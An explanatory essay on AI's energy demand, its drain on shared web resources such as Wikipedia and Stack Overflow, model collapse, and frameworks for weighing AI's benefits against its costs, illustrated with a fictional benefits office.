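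A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold every year, and that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text would take less than 4 TWh a year. But people now also use AI to make videos and run agents that work on problems, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple reply. Efforts to reduce AI's energy use should therefore focus more on the kinds of tasks people give it than on the number of questions they ask.

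### Savings in grids and industry

AI can also save energy. Factories can use it to adjust their processes, and grid operators to predict faults or safely send more power through their lines. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that sensors and AI-based management could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. It now estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

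The savings from AI are less certain than its energy use, so the trade-off may be less favourable than it looks. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on other companies adopting AI widely. Energy firms told the IEA that their main obstacle to adopting AI was a lack of digital skills, and policies to promote AI cover less than half of the world's energy demand. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is adopting these tools too slowly to keep pace with data centres. Many of the savings may also need only modest software, so they can't justify every data centre built to train chatbots.

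But if AI makes economies grow faster, people will buy more things that take energy to make and run. The IEA estimates that this could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel much or all of the 3% saving. It adds that energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than this extra growth will.

Measured savings are smaller in scale but more reliable. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an AI system run the cooling at two real facilities and compared it with the usual controls. It used about 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other. Two facilities are too few for a global estimate, but the results make the IEA's figure of a 3 to 10 percentage point reduction in heavy industry's energy costs seem quite possible.

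### Who pays for the grid

AI companies and their users benefit from a data centre wherever they are, while its neighbours live with the power lines and noise, which helps explain why so many towns voted against data centres. Whether the neighbours also pay higher electricity bills depends on the local grid. If power is scarce, the utility has to build more capacity to serve a large new customer, and it may spread the cost over everyone's bills. A data centre with steady demand can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because it pays a share of the fixed costs.

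The harm to the climate is spread over everyone and lasts much longer. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the world's power sector emissions. Some American developers are building their own gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and it will probably still be there when the servers are obsolete.

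The risk to ordinary customers comes partly from bad forecasts. Data center developers often request a larger connection than they need at first, then add servers gradually. A utility that has built for the full amount has to recover the money from somebody. Regulators can require developers in advance to pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they never install the servers.

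## How AI uses up and pollutes shared information

When an AI company copies an encyclopedia to train a model, the encyclopedia's owner pays for the servers that send out the pages. Open websites and bandwidth are part of the digital commons, the shared digital resources that many can use and no one fully controls. AI can overload these resources and fill them with unreliable text, and it may draw away the people who maintain them.

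### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin described the general problem in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). He imagined herdsmen who share a pasture and can each add animals to it. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra sheep is worth £10 to its owner but eats grass worth £20 to the group. Each herdsman bears a tenth of that loss, or £2. The table shows what one herdsman, Alice, gains or loses.

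| | Nobody else adds a sheep | All nine others add a sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Alice adds none | £0 | −£18 |
| Alice adds a sheep | +£8 | −£10 |

Alice is £8 better off with the extra sheep whatever the others do, and the same is true for each of them. But if all ten add a sheep, each ends up £10 worse off than if nobody had. Herdsmen who keep reasoning this way eventually ruin the pasture. Hardin thought pollution worked similarly, because a factory that dumps waste in a river saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers only a fraction of the damage.

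Greco and Floridi applied this model to the infosphere in *The tragedy of the digital commons* (2004). They warn against making the same mistake about digital resources that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made about the sea in 1625, when he wrote that it was large enough for every nation to fish without harming the others. In their account, users can exhaust a shared resource such as bandwidth because they don't pay in proportion to what they use. Users can also pollute it, as spammers did when junk messages grew to more than 45% of email traffic.

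Greco and Floridi worried mainly that bringing more people online would add users faster than the infosphere could handle. That fear now looks exaggerated, since network operators built far more capacity and email providers learned to filter spam. Their remarks about artificial agents hold up better. A worm, a program that spreads copies of itself between computers, can use up bandwidth and flood a network with redundant data. Greco and Floridi thought artificial agents were the easier problem, because building well-behaved ones would be hard but wouldn't create a new problem, whereas bringing more people online might. But the companies that build the agents may be in Alice's position. If one company slows down its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, it bears the whole delay, while most of the benefit goes to the site and its other users.

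### What a copy costs

Unlike eating grass, downloading a file leaves the original in place. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, and Mökander counts this among the advantages of digital technology. For the same reason, Greco and Floridi rejected Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman's claim to have found a digital tragedy of the commons. Adar and Huberman had shown that about 70% of users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, shared nothing, while 1% of the hosts supplied about half the answers to requests. Greco and Floridi called this a missed opportunity, since people who took files without sharing any left the network no worse off.

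This distinction works for songs but less well for an encyclopedia. A bus timetable or an article about a country's government becomes wrong if nobody updates it. Shared information of this kind needs constant work, so a lack of contributors can eventually destroy it.

Serving copies also costs money. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes the costs for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation keeps temporary copies of recently requested pages in data centres close to readers. These copies serve many readers' requests cheaply because people tend to read the same articles. Crawlers read in bulk and fetch obscure pages too, so more of their requests have to go to the core data centres, which costs more. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.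 If both figures cover the same sites, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

The bandwidth used to download images and videos had also grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. When Jimmy Carter died that December, many readers played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of the foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation could normally have handled such a surge, but the bots had used up much of its spare capacity.

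Smaller organisations have less capacity to spare. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar problems at open-source software projects. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote that year that fending off crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time, depending on the week.

The foundation had contributed to its own problem. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that the foundation offered Wikipedia's text as a bulk download but had not offered one for its images and videos for over a decade. Mueller replied that companies want tools that work on every site, and that bots scrape even the text already available in bulk. A bulk download of images and videos would therefore help researchers who want to behave well, but probably wouldn't stop the heaviest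 users.

### Readers who no longer visit

Websites long tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return. A chatbot or search summary can answer a reader's question directly, using what the model learned from those sites. If fewer people visit the sites as a result, fewer may contribute to them, and machine-written text may replace what those people would have written. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

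Google now shows AI Overviews, short machine-written answers, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits with one. Google may show Overviews mostly for questions that need no further reading, so this comparison could exaggerate their effect. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users any more satisfied.

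The effect on Wikipedia seems to be smaller. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. After the US change, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

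Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews for only some searches, so the loss among affected searches was probably larger than the estimate. The estimate depends on the assumption that visits to the different language editions would have moved in parallel without Overviews. It would become statistically uncertain if those trends had diverged by even half the largest gap seen in the months beforehand. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

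Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report that bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. They also cite the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, which it attributed to generative AI and search summaries. That comparison can't separate AI from other causes, such as young people getting information from videos. It also depends on telling people from bots, and the foundation revised its figures after discovering that many apparently human visits in May and June 2025 had come from bots built to escape detection. An essay in The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, argues that the real human audience is probably smaller still.

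It is less certain that losing readers also means losing editors. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in a draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible, because people usually start editing after noticing a mistake while reading. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't measure editing, and an earlier study they cite found clearer evidence that ChatGPT caused a drop in readership than that it caused a drop in editing. ChatGPT may mostly draw away people who wanted one fact and would never have edited anything.

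### Questions that nobody posts

The evidence on contributions is better for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Its archive helped to train the chatbots that now compete with it. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most. This is consistent with people asking ChatGPT instead, since its training data included the most examples of those languages.

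Some of the missing questions are no great loss. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about 33% of Stack Overflow questions before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its arrival, and the site had probably answered many of them several times already. But everyone who later had the same problem could read the answer to a new question, whereas a chatbot's answer normally reaches one person. If the chatbot's company trains on that conversation, its next model may improve, but the company controls that knowledge and the public archive doesn't improve.

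Chatbots don't explain every decline. On a sister site for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the site had lost many of its experts before chatbots could write useful code. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022.

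Reddit, a large discussion site, shows no comparable loss. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in posts seeking information. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study in which comments on Reddit increased after Google introduced Overviews, perhaps because Overviews often link to it. People may also go to Reddit for experience a chatbot doesn't have, such as owning a particular car or taking a particular medicine. Contributions seem most likely to fall where a chatbot's answer is a good substitute for a person's.

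### Machine-written pages

Programs wrote encyclopedia articles long before ChatGPT. Seets and colleagues describe Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson that creates articles in Swedish and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Largely because of such bots, Cebuano has more Wikipedia articles than any language except English, though few people edit them. Approved bots also make nearly 40% of all Wikipedia edits, some of which repair links or remove vandalism.

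Machine-written text is therefore pollution when it is unreliable and its author leaves the checking to others, not merely because a machine wrote it. Someone can generate an article with ten references in a minute, and a volunteer may then need an hour to discover that three of them don't exist. Those fake references are entropy in Floridi's sense, and the person who added them does almost none of the work of finding them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article, reports that Wikipedia's editors now have to spend time checking huge amounts of such text.

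Nobody knows exactly how much of the web machines have written, because researchers have to rely on imperfect detectors. The marketing firm Graphite applied one to 65,000 English-language articles and estimated in 2025 that machines had been writing about half of new articles since late 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. If p is the true share of machine-written articles, the share it flags is

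0.994p + 0.042(1 − p).

When the detector flags 50% of articles, about 48% are machine-written, so its known errors barely change the estimate. They would matter much more if machine-written articles were rare. If the detector flagged 5% of a collection, people could have written most of the flagged articles, because false alarms alone would account for 4.2% of the collection.

Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff avoided this problem in a 2024 study of Wikipedia by setting their detectors to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged about 5% of new English articles from August 2024, which suggests that machines had written at least 4%. This correction assumes that people still write as they did before ChatGPT. Detectors that worked well on older output may also miss text from newer models or text that someone has edited. Counting articles also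 doesn't measure how many people read them. Graphite found that people had written most of the articles in Google's results, so many machine-written pages probably have almost no readers.

### Model collapse

Machine-written text could also harm the models that later learn from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in an influential 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation model collapse.

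When AI models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one article in a thousand is about a particular dialect, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. A random sample of a thousand of its articles has a 37% chance of containing none about the dialect. A model trained only on a sample with none would not learn that the dialect exists, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Training errors add to the problem, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

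In the most severe version of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original articles after the first generation. When they kept 10% of the articles, the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value, because each generation adds less error than the one before. The limit is the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

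Accumulation describes the web better, since old human writing stays online when new chatbot text is added. But accumulation doesn't make synthetic data harmless. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed that even a small fraction of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their result concerns stalled improvement rather than output degrading into nonsense, so the two findings are compatible.

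By late 2026 the dramatic prediction had failed. Developers deliberately train models on machine-made text, and the models have become far more capable. A program can check much of this text, such as solved mathematics problems and working code. Checking adds information from outside the model, because it removes wrong answers that the next model would otherwise learn. It does little to protect the history of a small town or the vocabulary of a minority language, where only someone who knows the subject may be able to spot mistakes. Old archives also don't cover new events, so AI companies still have a reason to want people to keep writing.

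### Ostrom's rules

Hardin thought that the way to save a commons was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed without either a distant government or private owners. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and it kept the herd in proportion to the hay the village could grow. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom set out eight features of arrangements that last:

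- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute
- a say in the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and increase with repeated offences
- cheap, quick ways to settle disputes
- governments that respect the users' right to organise themselves
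- for large resources, smaller groups working within bigger ones

Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

Wikipedia's editing community has many of these features. Editors write most of their own rules, watch one another's changes and usually warn people before blocking them. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete obviously unreviewed AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion. Evidence that an article is unreviewed includes invented references and sentences that a chatbot addressed to its user. The rule only forbids conduct, but it corrects an imbalance, because an article that takes a minute to generate can take an hour to check.

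Crawling lacks even clear boundaries on who collects data and how much they take. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that any program can use another crawler's name, so a site that blocks one bot may also block others that behave well. Some large companies don't know how much they take, because several of their teams collect the same data separately. An agreement among AI companies to crawl slowly would need some way to identify the crawlers that broke it.

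### Crawler controls and paid access

Website owners have traditionally used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file can't enforce these instructions, and Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore it and get around limits on the number of requests. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that in a single year, these files came to restrict at least 28% of the text from the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of training data. University researchers and archives that respect the restrictions lose access to this text, while crawlers that ignore them can still collect it.

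Other controls change the environment that crawlers work in. Some open-source projects make a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page. A one-second puzzle barely delays a reader, but a crawler that had to solve one for each of ten million pages would need about 116 days of computing time. In Hardin's terms, this is like charging herders for the grass their sheep eat. The puzzle also excludes people whose browsers don't run scripts, and a rich company may just pay for the computing. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system for charging crawlers for access.

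Strict limits can harm the openness they are supposed to protect. In April 2025 Wikimedia's policy was that bots should download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. Seets and colleagues put the total size of Wikipedia's articles and uploaded files at about 775 terabytes, which would take nearly eight years to copy at that speed. Anyone unhappy with the foundation has a right to copy the whole project and start a rival, as the editor who commented on the article by Mueller and colleagues pointed out, but that right restrains the foundation only if people can use it in practice.

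Paid access gives heavy users a better alternative to scraping. Wikipedia's licence lets companies reuse its articles for free, so the Wikimedia Foundation sells fast, reliable delivery of them through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers. These measures are also environmental design, and they work best together, since few companies will pay for what they can easily scrape. Charging heavy users also comes close to Ostrom's principle of matching what people take to what they contribute. The fees can pay for servers, but they can't directly replace volunteers.

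### Licences and labels

Licensing agreements set conditions on the content itself. In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply its archive to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest, and the company restored the answers and suspended several accounts. The company was selling access to unpaid work, so the deal gave users no new reason to write. A licence mostly forbids conduct, because it relies on courts to stop anyone who copies without permission.

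Many open licences also require attribution. Petrillo and Müller consider attribution essential because readers who learn where an answer came from may visit, edit or donate. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Wikipedia lost visits even though AI Overviews cite it more often than almost any other source. They suggest that platforms could share revenue with sources according to how much each contributed to an answer. Wikipedia might benefit more from a prominent link inviting readers to correct the article than from the revenue.

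Provenance labels deal with pollution by showing which content is machine-made. The EU's AI Act requires developers to add these labels in a form that software can detect. For text, a developer can build in a watermark by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that a detector recognises. Beyond the legal rule, a watermark changes the environment itself, because search engines and model developers can use it to filter pages automatically.

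Paraphrasing a passage can remove a text watermark, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are more useful to an AI company that wants to keep its own output out of its training data than to a Wikipedia editor facing someone trying to deceive her.

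## How to weigh gains against costs

AI helps radiologists find more cancers, and it also takes readers away from Wikipedia. Governments have to decide which uses of AI to fund, allow or forbid, even though they can't simply subtract one effect from the other. Floridi's policy work includes a scheme for sorting AI's effects and a filter for choosing among designs. Neither shows how much of one benefit to give up for another, so officials also need methods from economics and law.

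### Use, misuse and underuse

The scheme comes from AI4People, the initiative that proposed five principles for AI. Floridi and colleagues name four opportunities from AI and pair each with a risk, which can come from inadvertent overuse or deliberate misuse. A society can also underuse AI and forgo its benefits, which are then opportunity costs. Floridi and colleagues discuss underuse only in general terms, so the last column applies the idea to their examples.

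| Opportunity | Risk from overuse or misuse | Opportunity cost of underuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-realisation: people have more time for the lives they want | AI devalues people's skills faster than they can learn new ones | People go on doing dull work that a machine could do |
| Agency: people can do more, better and faster | Nobody takes responsibility for what an opaque system decides | Fewer people share in the extra ability to get things done |
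| Societal capabilities: societies can cure diseases or run transport better | People lose control of important decisions | Diseases go uncured and resources go to waste |
| Social cohesion: people can coordinate on problems such as climate change | Constant nudging erodes people's ability to decide for themselves | Efforts to coordinate keep failing |

In an earlier version of the scheme, *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, Cowls and Floridi thought the danger to workers lay in how quickly their skills would lose value. The published paper makes an important addition, the unequal distribution of costs and benefits, and calls for solidarity between the people AI disadvantages today and those it will benefit tomorrow. The addition was a good one if AI is keeping some young Americans out of their first jobs while saving money for the employers who would have hired them.

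Floridi and colleagues define "use" as good use, so the table can't help a hospital decide whether it is using AI or overusing it. For example, the software in the Polish colonoscopy clinics helps doctors find growths while it is on, but may make them worse at finding growths without it. Underuse has the same problem, because it covers only benefits that a society forgoes for "the wrong reasons", such as fear, ignorance or badly designed regulation, and someone has to judge the reasons first. A town that turns down a data centre because of the noise may be right to do so.

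The table is still a useful checklist, mainly because its last column covers benefits that people never received. Few people complain about these, so they are easier to overlook than the harms a system causes, which its victims can complain about.

### What underuse costs

Ugo Pagallo, the legal scholar who defended soft law in the symposium on Floridi's book, has tried to estimate these forgone benefits. In *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) define the opportunity cost as the productivity and quality a health system would gain from AI, minus the price of buying and maintaining it. This is a sensible starting point, as long as any harm to patients counts as a loss of quality.

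Underuse of AI has many causes. Public hospitals in France face complicated purchasing rules, and doctors worry about who will be liable if a system harms a patient. In a 2019 survey of French university hospitals, 81% called AI a very important subject, but 24% said it wasn't really a priority for them. Some doctors also have good reasons for ignoring a tool. One team got clinicians to use a decision-support system more by making it send fewer alerts, so those who had ignored it before were probably responding sensibly to a bad design.

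The estimates of cost are much weaker than the list of causes. In the Syndicate symposium, Pagallo cites opportunity costs of about 15% for outpatient care in the United States and £10 million a year for Britain's National Health Service. He estimates that underuse costs Italy 1% to 2% of its GDP. Floridi replied that this was compelling evidence, but the figures can't all measure the same thing. The American figure is the value of the time patients spend travelling, waiting and seeing a doctor, and AI could save only part of it. The British figure is less than 0.01% of the health service's budget, while the Italian one is roughly €20 billion to €40 billion a year.

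Pagallo and colleagues concede that research on the losses from underusing AI is in its infancy, and Floridi called for better ways to measure underuse in both health and taxation. Randomised trials are probably the best source of evidence. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, measured how much reading time AI saves radiologists. A health service that could run the same system but chooses not to gives up roughly that much time, though it saves the price of the software.

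### The dual advantage

Floridi thinks the "dual advantage" of soft ethics can reduce underuse and misuse together. One half is what his shorter article on soft ethics calls an opportunity strategy, in which an organisation looks for welcome uses and balances caution against a duty not to omit what it could and should do. The other half is risk management, which means avoiding harmful mistakes.

The two support each other. Suppose a hospital wants software to read patients' scans. If it consults patients early, it may learn that they are happy with the software but object to the supplier keeping the images. It can then change the contract and go ahead. Without asking, it might drop the project for fear of a scandal.

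Floridi and colleagues add that this works only where people trust the organisation, know who is responsible, can get redress, and believe the risks can be prevented, reduced or insured against. Floridi concludes that "those who spend more spend less", but he gives no figures.

Floridi's argument is most convincing for organisations that suffer when they cause harm. A bank may lose customers after a scandal, but people who depend on a welfare agency can't take their claims to a competitor. Robodebt harmed claimants for years before the Australian government had to repay them. Such an agency may gain little from behaving better, so a legislature or a regulator has to require it to.

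### Floridi's filter

To choose among possible designs, Floridi proposes what he calls a digital ethics impact assessment. It has four steps:

1. Find out what is feasible.
2. Within that, favour what is environmentally sustainable.
3. Then favour what is socially acceptable.
4. Ideally, choose what is socially preferable.

A town might receive several proposals for a data centre. One has no prospect of a grid connection, so it isn't feasible. Another would burn gas for thirty years, which arguably isn't sustainable. Residents would vote down a third because of the noise, so it isn't acceptable. If two proposals remain, the town might prefer the one that would warm nearby homes with its waste heat. A preferable design is one that people would actively choose rather than just put up with.

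If sustainability is judged before acceptability, an unsustainable project is rejected however popular it is. But Floridi writes of "privileging" what is sustainable, which is weaker than excluding everything else. Sustainability is also a matter of degree, and he doesn't say how much pollution is too much.

A larger gap is that the second step protects only the biosphere, since Floridi admits he has only a placeholder for the infosphere's counterpart to sustainability. A search engine's AI-written summaries could therefore pass all four steps even though they may reduce the visits that bring Wikipedia new editors. The summaries are feasible, each one uses little electricity, and users may like them.

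An extra step could be to check whether a service draws on shared information faster than people renew it. Foresters ask much the same question about timber, and researchers can at least count readers, editors and new articles. But this check would miss harms that don't use anything up, such as a chatbot misleading voters. Floridi is looking for a single standard, but the infosphere may need several.

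### A fictional benefits office

The filter also gives little help when several designs are feasible, sustainable and acceptable, and each is better in a different way. In a fictional example, an office that decides 100,000 benefit claims a year has three designs to choose from. In the manual design, caseworkers do everything. In the AI-assisted design, software collects the records and suggests a decision, but a caseworker decides. In the fully automated design, the software decides alone.

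| | Manual | AI-assisted | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per claim | €40 | €18 | €5 |
| Cost per year | €4.0m | €1.8m | €0.5m |
| Time to a decision | 20 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Share of claims wrongly refused | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Wrong refusals per year | 4,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

By Floridi's test, a design is efficient if it can't meet one requirement better without meeting another worse. Economists call this Pareto efficiency. If the office wants low costs, quick decisions and few wrong refusals, the manual design is inefficient, because the assisted design is better on all three. The office can therefore rule out the manual design without deciding whether money matters more than mistakes.

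Efficiency can't settle the choice between the other two designs, because both are efficient. The assisted one makes fewer mistakes, while the automated one is cheaper and faster. The automated design would still be efficient if it wrongly refused 60% of claims, because no other design on the list would be as cheap or as fast. An efficient design also isn't always better than an inefficient one. The manual design is inefficient, but it wrongly refuses 2,000 fewer people than the automated one.

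Even the case against the manual design depends on which requirements the office lists. Much of the €2.2 million it would save with the assisted design would probably come from employing fewer caseworkers. If the office also wanted to protect their jobs, the manual design would be efficient after all. Economists usually apply Pareto's test to people rather than requirements, so a change counts as an improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off. Switching to the assisted design might fail that test too, since some of the 3,000 people it wrongly refuses might have got their money under the manual one.

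Floridi accepts that efficiency does not determine such choices. "There is no Leibnizian 'calculemus' in the logic of design", he writes, referring to Leibniz's hope that people could settle disputes by calculation. But calculation can still make the choice clearer.

### Putting a price on a wrong refusal

Cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect in money and favours the design with the largest net gain. Moving from the assisted design to full automation would save €1.3 million a year and add 3,000 wrong refusals:

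€1,300,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ €433

Automation is therefore worthwhile only if the average wrong refusal does less than about €433 of harm. This limit leaves out the value of faster decisions. Each claimant would wait five fewer days, saving 500,000 days in total. If a day's wait costs a claimant €1, the gain from automation rises to €1.8 million and the limit rises to €600.

The harm from a wrong refusal includes the hours a claimant spends on an appeal, the office's cost of hearing it, interest on any loan she needs and the worry of falling behind with the rent. How to count the unpaid benefit is less obvious. Economists often treat it as a transfer, because taxpayers keep whatever the claimant doesn't get. But €500 matters much more to someone without savings than to millions of taxpayers who share it. Analysts can give extra weight to poor people's losses, but they then have to choose how much.

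Automation looks like a bad idea on these figures, because a claimant who can't pay her rent could easily suffer more than €600 of harm. The answer might change if the office corrected most mistakes within a few days.

It would also have to know how often the software is wrong. Suppose experts recheck a random sample of 1,000 automated decisions and find 60 wrong refusals. The true rate is probably between about 4.5% and 7.5%. If the assisted design's rate is exactly 3%, automation would add between 1,500 and 4,500 wrong refusals, and the limit of €433 could be from about €290 to €870. The office should publish that range with the estimate.

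Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. It can favour a design if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even when nobody intends to do so.

### Scoring without prices

An office that doesn't want to put a price on a mistake can use multi-criteria scoring. It might give the worst design on each criterion 0 points and the best 100, place the others in between, and average each design's scores.

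| | Manual | AI-assisted | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 63 | 100 |
| Time | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 22 | 79 | 67 |

If cost, time and wrong refusals are weighted equally, the assisted design ranks first. Automation ranks first if wrong refusals get less than about 24% of the total weight and cost and time split the rest equally. The office still has to decide how much mistakes matter, but it expresses this as a percentage weight rather than an amount in euros.

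This way of scoring can also give absurd results. Suppose the office drops the manual design before scoring because the assisted one is better on every count. The assisted design is then the worse of the remaining two on cost and time, so it scores 0 on both. Its average falls to 33 and automation wins with 67, even though neither design has changed. The office can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example by giving 100 points for no wrong refusals and 0 for a rate of 10%.

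Scoring is most useful for things without an obvious price, such as whether claimants can speak to a person. It protects minorities poorly, because a high score for cost can offset a very low score on something else.

### Limits that savings can't buy

A rights-based approach sets limits that a design must respect however much money it saves. To apply this approach, the office has to know which claimants the mistakes harm. Suppose 10,000 of its claimants have irregular records because they change jobs often or work for several employers at once, and that they receive 30% of the wrong refusals under the manual and assisted designs but 80% under full automation.

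| Wrong refusals | Manual | AI-assisted | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 claimants with irregular records | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (9%) | 4,800 (48%) |
| 90,000 other claimants | 2,800 (3.1%) | 2,100 (2.3%) | 1,200 (1.3%) |

Full automation is the best design by every measure for nine claimants in ten, but it would wrongly refuse nearly half the claims of people with irregular records. It would probably still win a vote among claimants, and it would pass the third step of Floridi's filter if "socially acceptable" meant that most people accept it.

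If the office decides that no group may have an error rate above 10%, it can use only the assisted design. Full automation exceeds that limit, and so does the manual design, which wrongly refuses 12% of claims from people with irregular records. Rights can therefore be a reason to adopt AI as well as to reject it, and someone who opposes the software on those claimants' behalf may be defending a system that treats them worse.

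The office still has to choose the limit and the groups it applies to. At 8% none of the three designs would pass, and at 15% the manual design would pass too. Anyone who can define groups freely will always find one above the limit, because the people who were wrongly refused form a group with an error rate of 100%. The office should therefore name the groups before it sees the results and give its reasons for choosing them, such as a law against discrimination or a known weakness in its records.

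It could also have the software decide claims from people with regular records and pass the rest to caseworkers using the assisted system. If the costs and error rates stay the same, this design would cost €630,000 a year and produce 2,100 wrong refusals. Compared with the assisted design, it would be cheaper, make fewer mistakes, and give most people a faster decision without delaying anyone else's. Compared with full automation, it would cost €130,000 more and prevent 3,900 wrong refusals, or about €33 for each one prevented.

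The savings might be smaller, because irregular claims take longer and the software would sometimes sort people wrongly. But even if each irregular claim cost €60, the total would be €1.05 million, well below the €1.8 million for the assisted design. The office could also let the software approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. Improving the options may do more good than perfecting the way we choose among them, which fits Floridi's view that designers should go back to earlier phases when the result is poor.

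### What the law requires in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, software that decides who is eligible for essential public benefits is high-risk. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The body must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they risk
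- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The high-risk rules for uses like this don't apply until December 2027, so the Act doesn't yet require the fictional office to do the assessment.

An office that wants to compare error rates between groups also needs to know who belongs to each group, which may mean using sensitive data about health or ethnicity. The European Union's Digital Omnibus states that biased tools for assessing permit or licence applications can shut some groups out of public services. It now lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct such bias. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the rule doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

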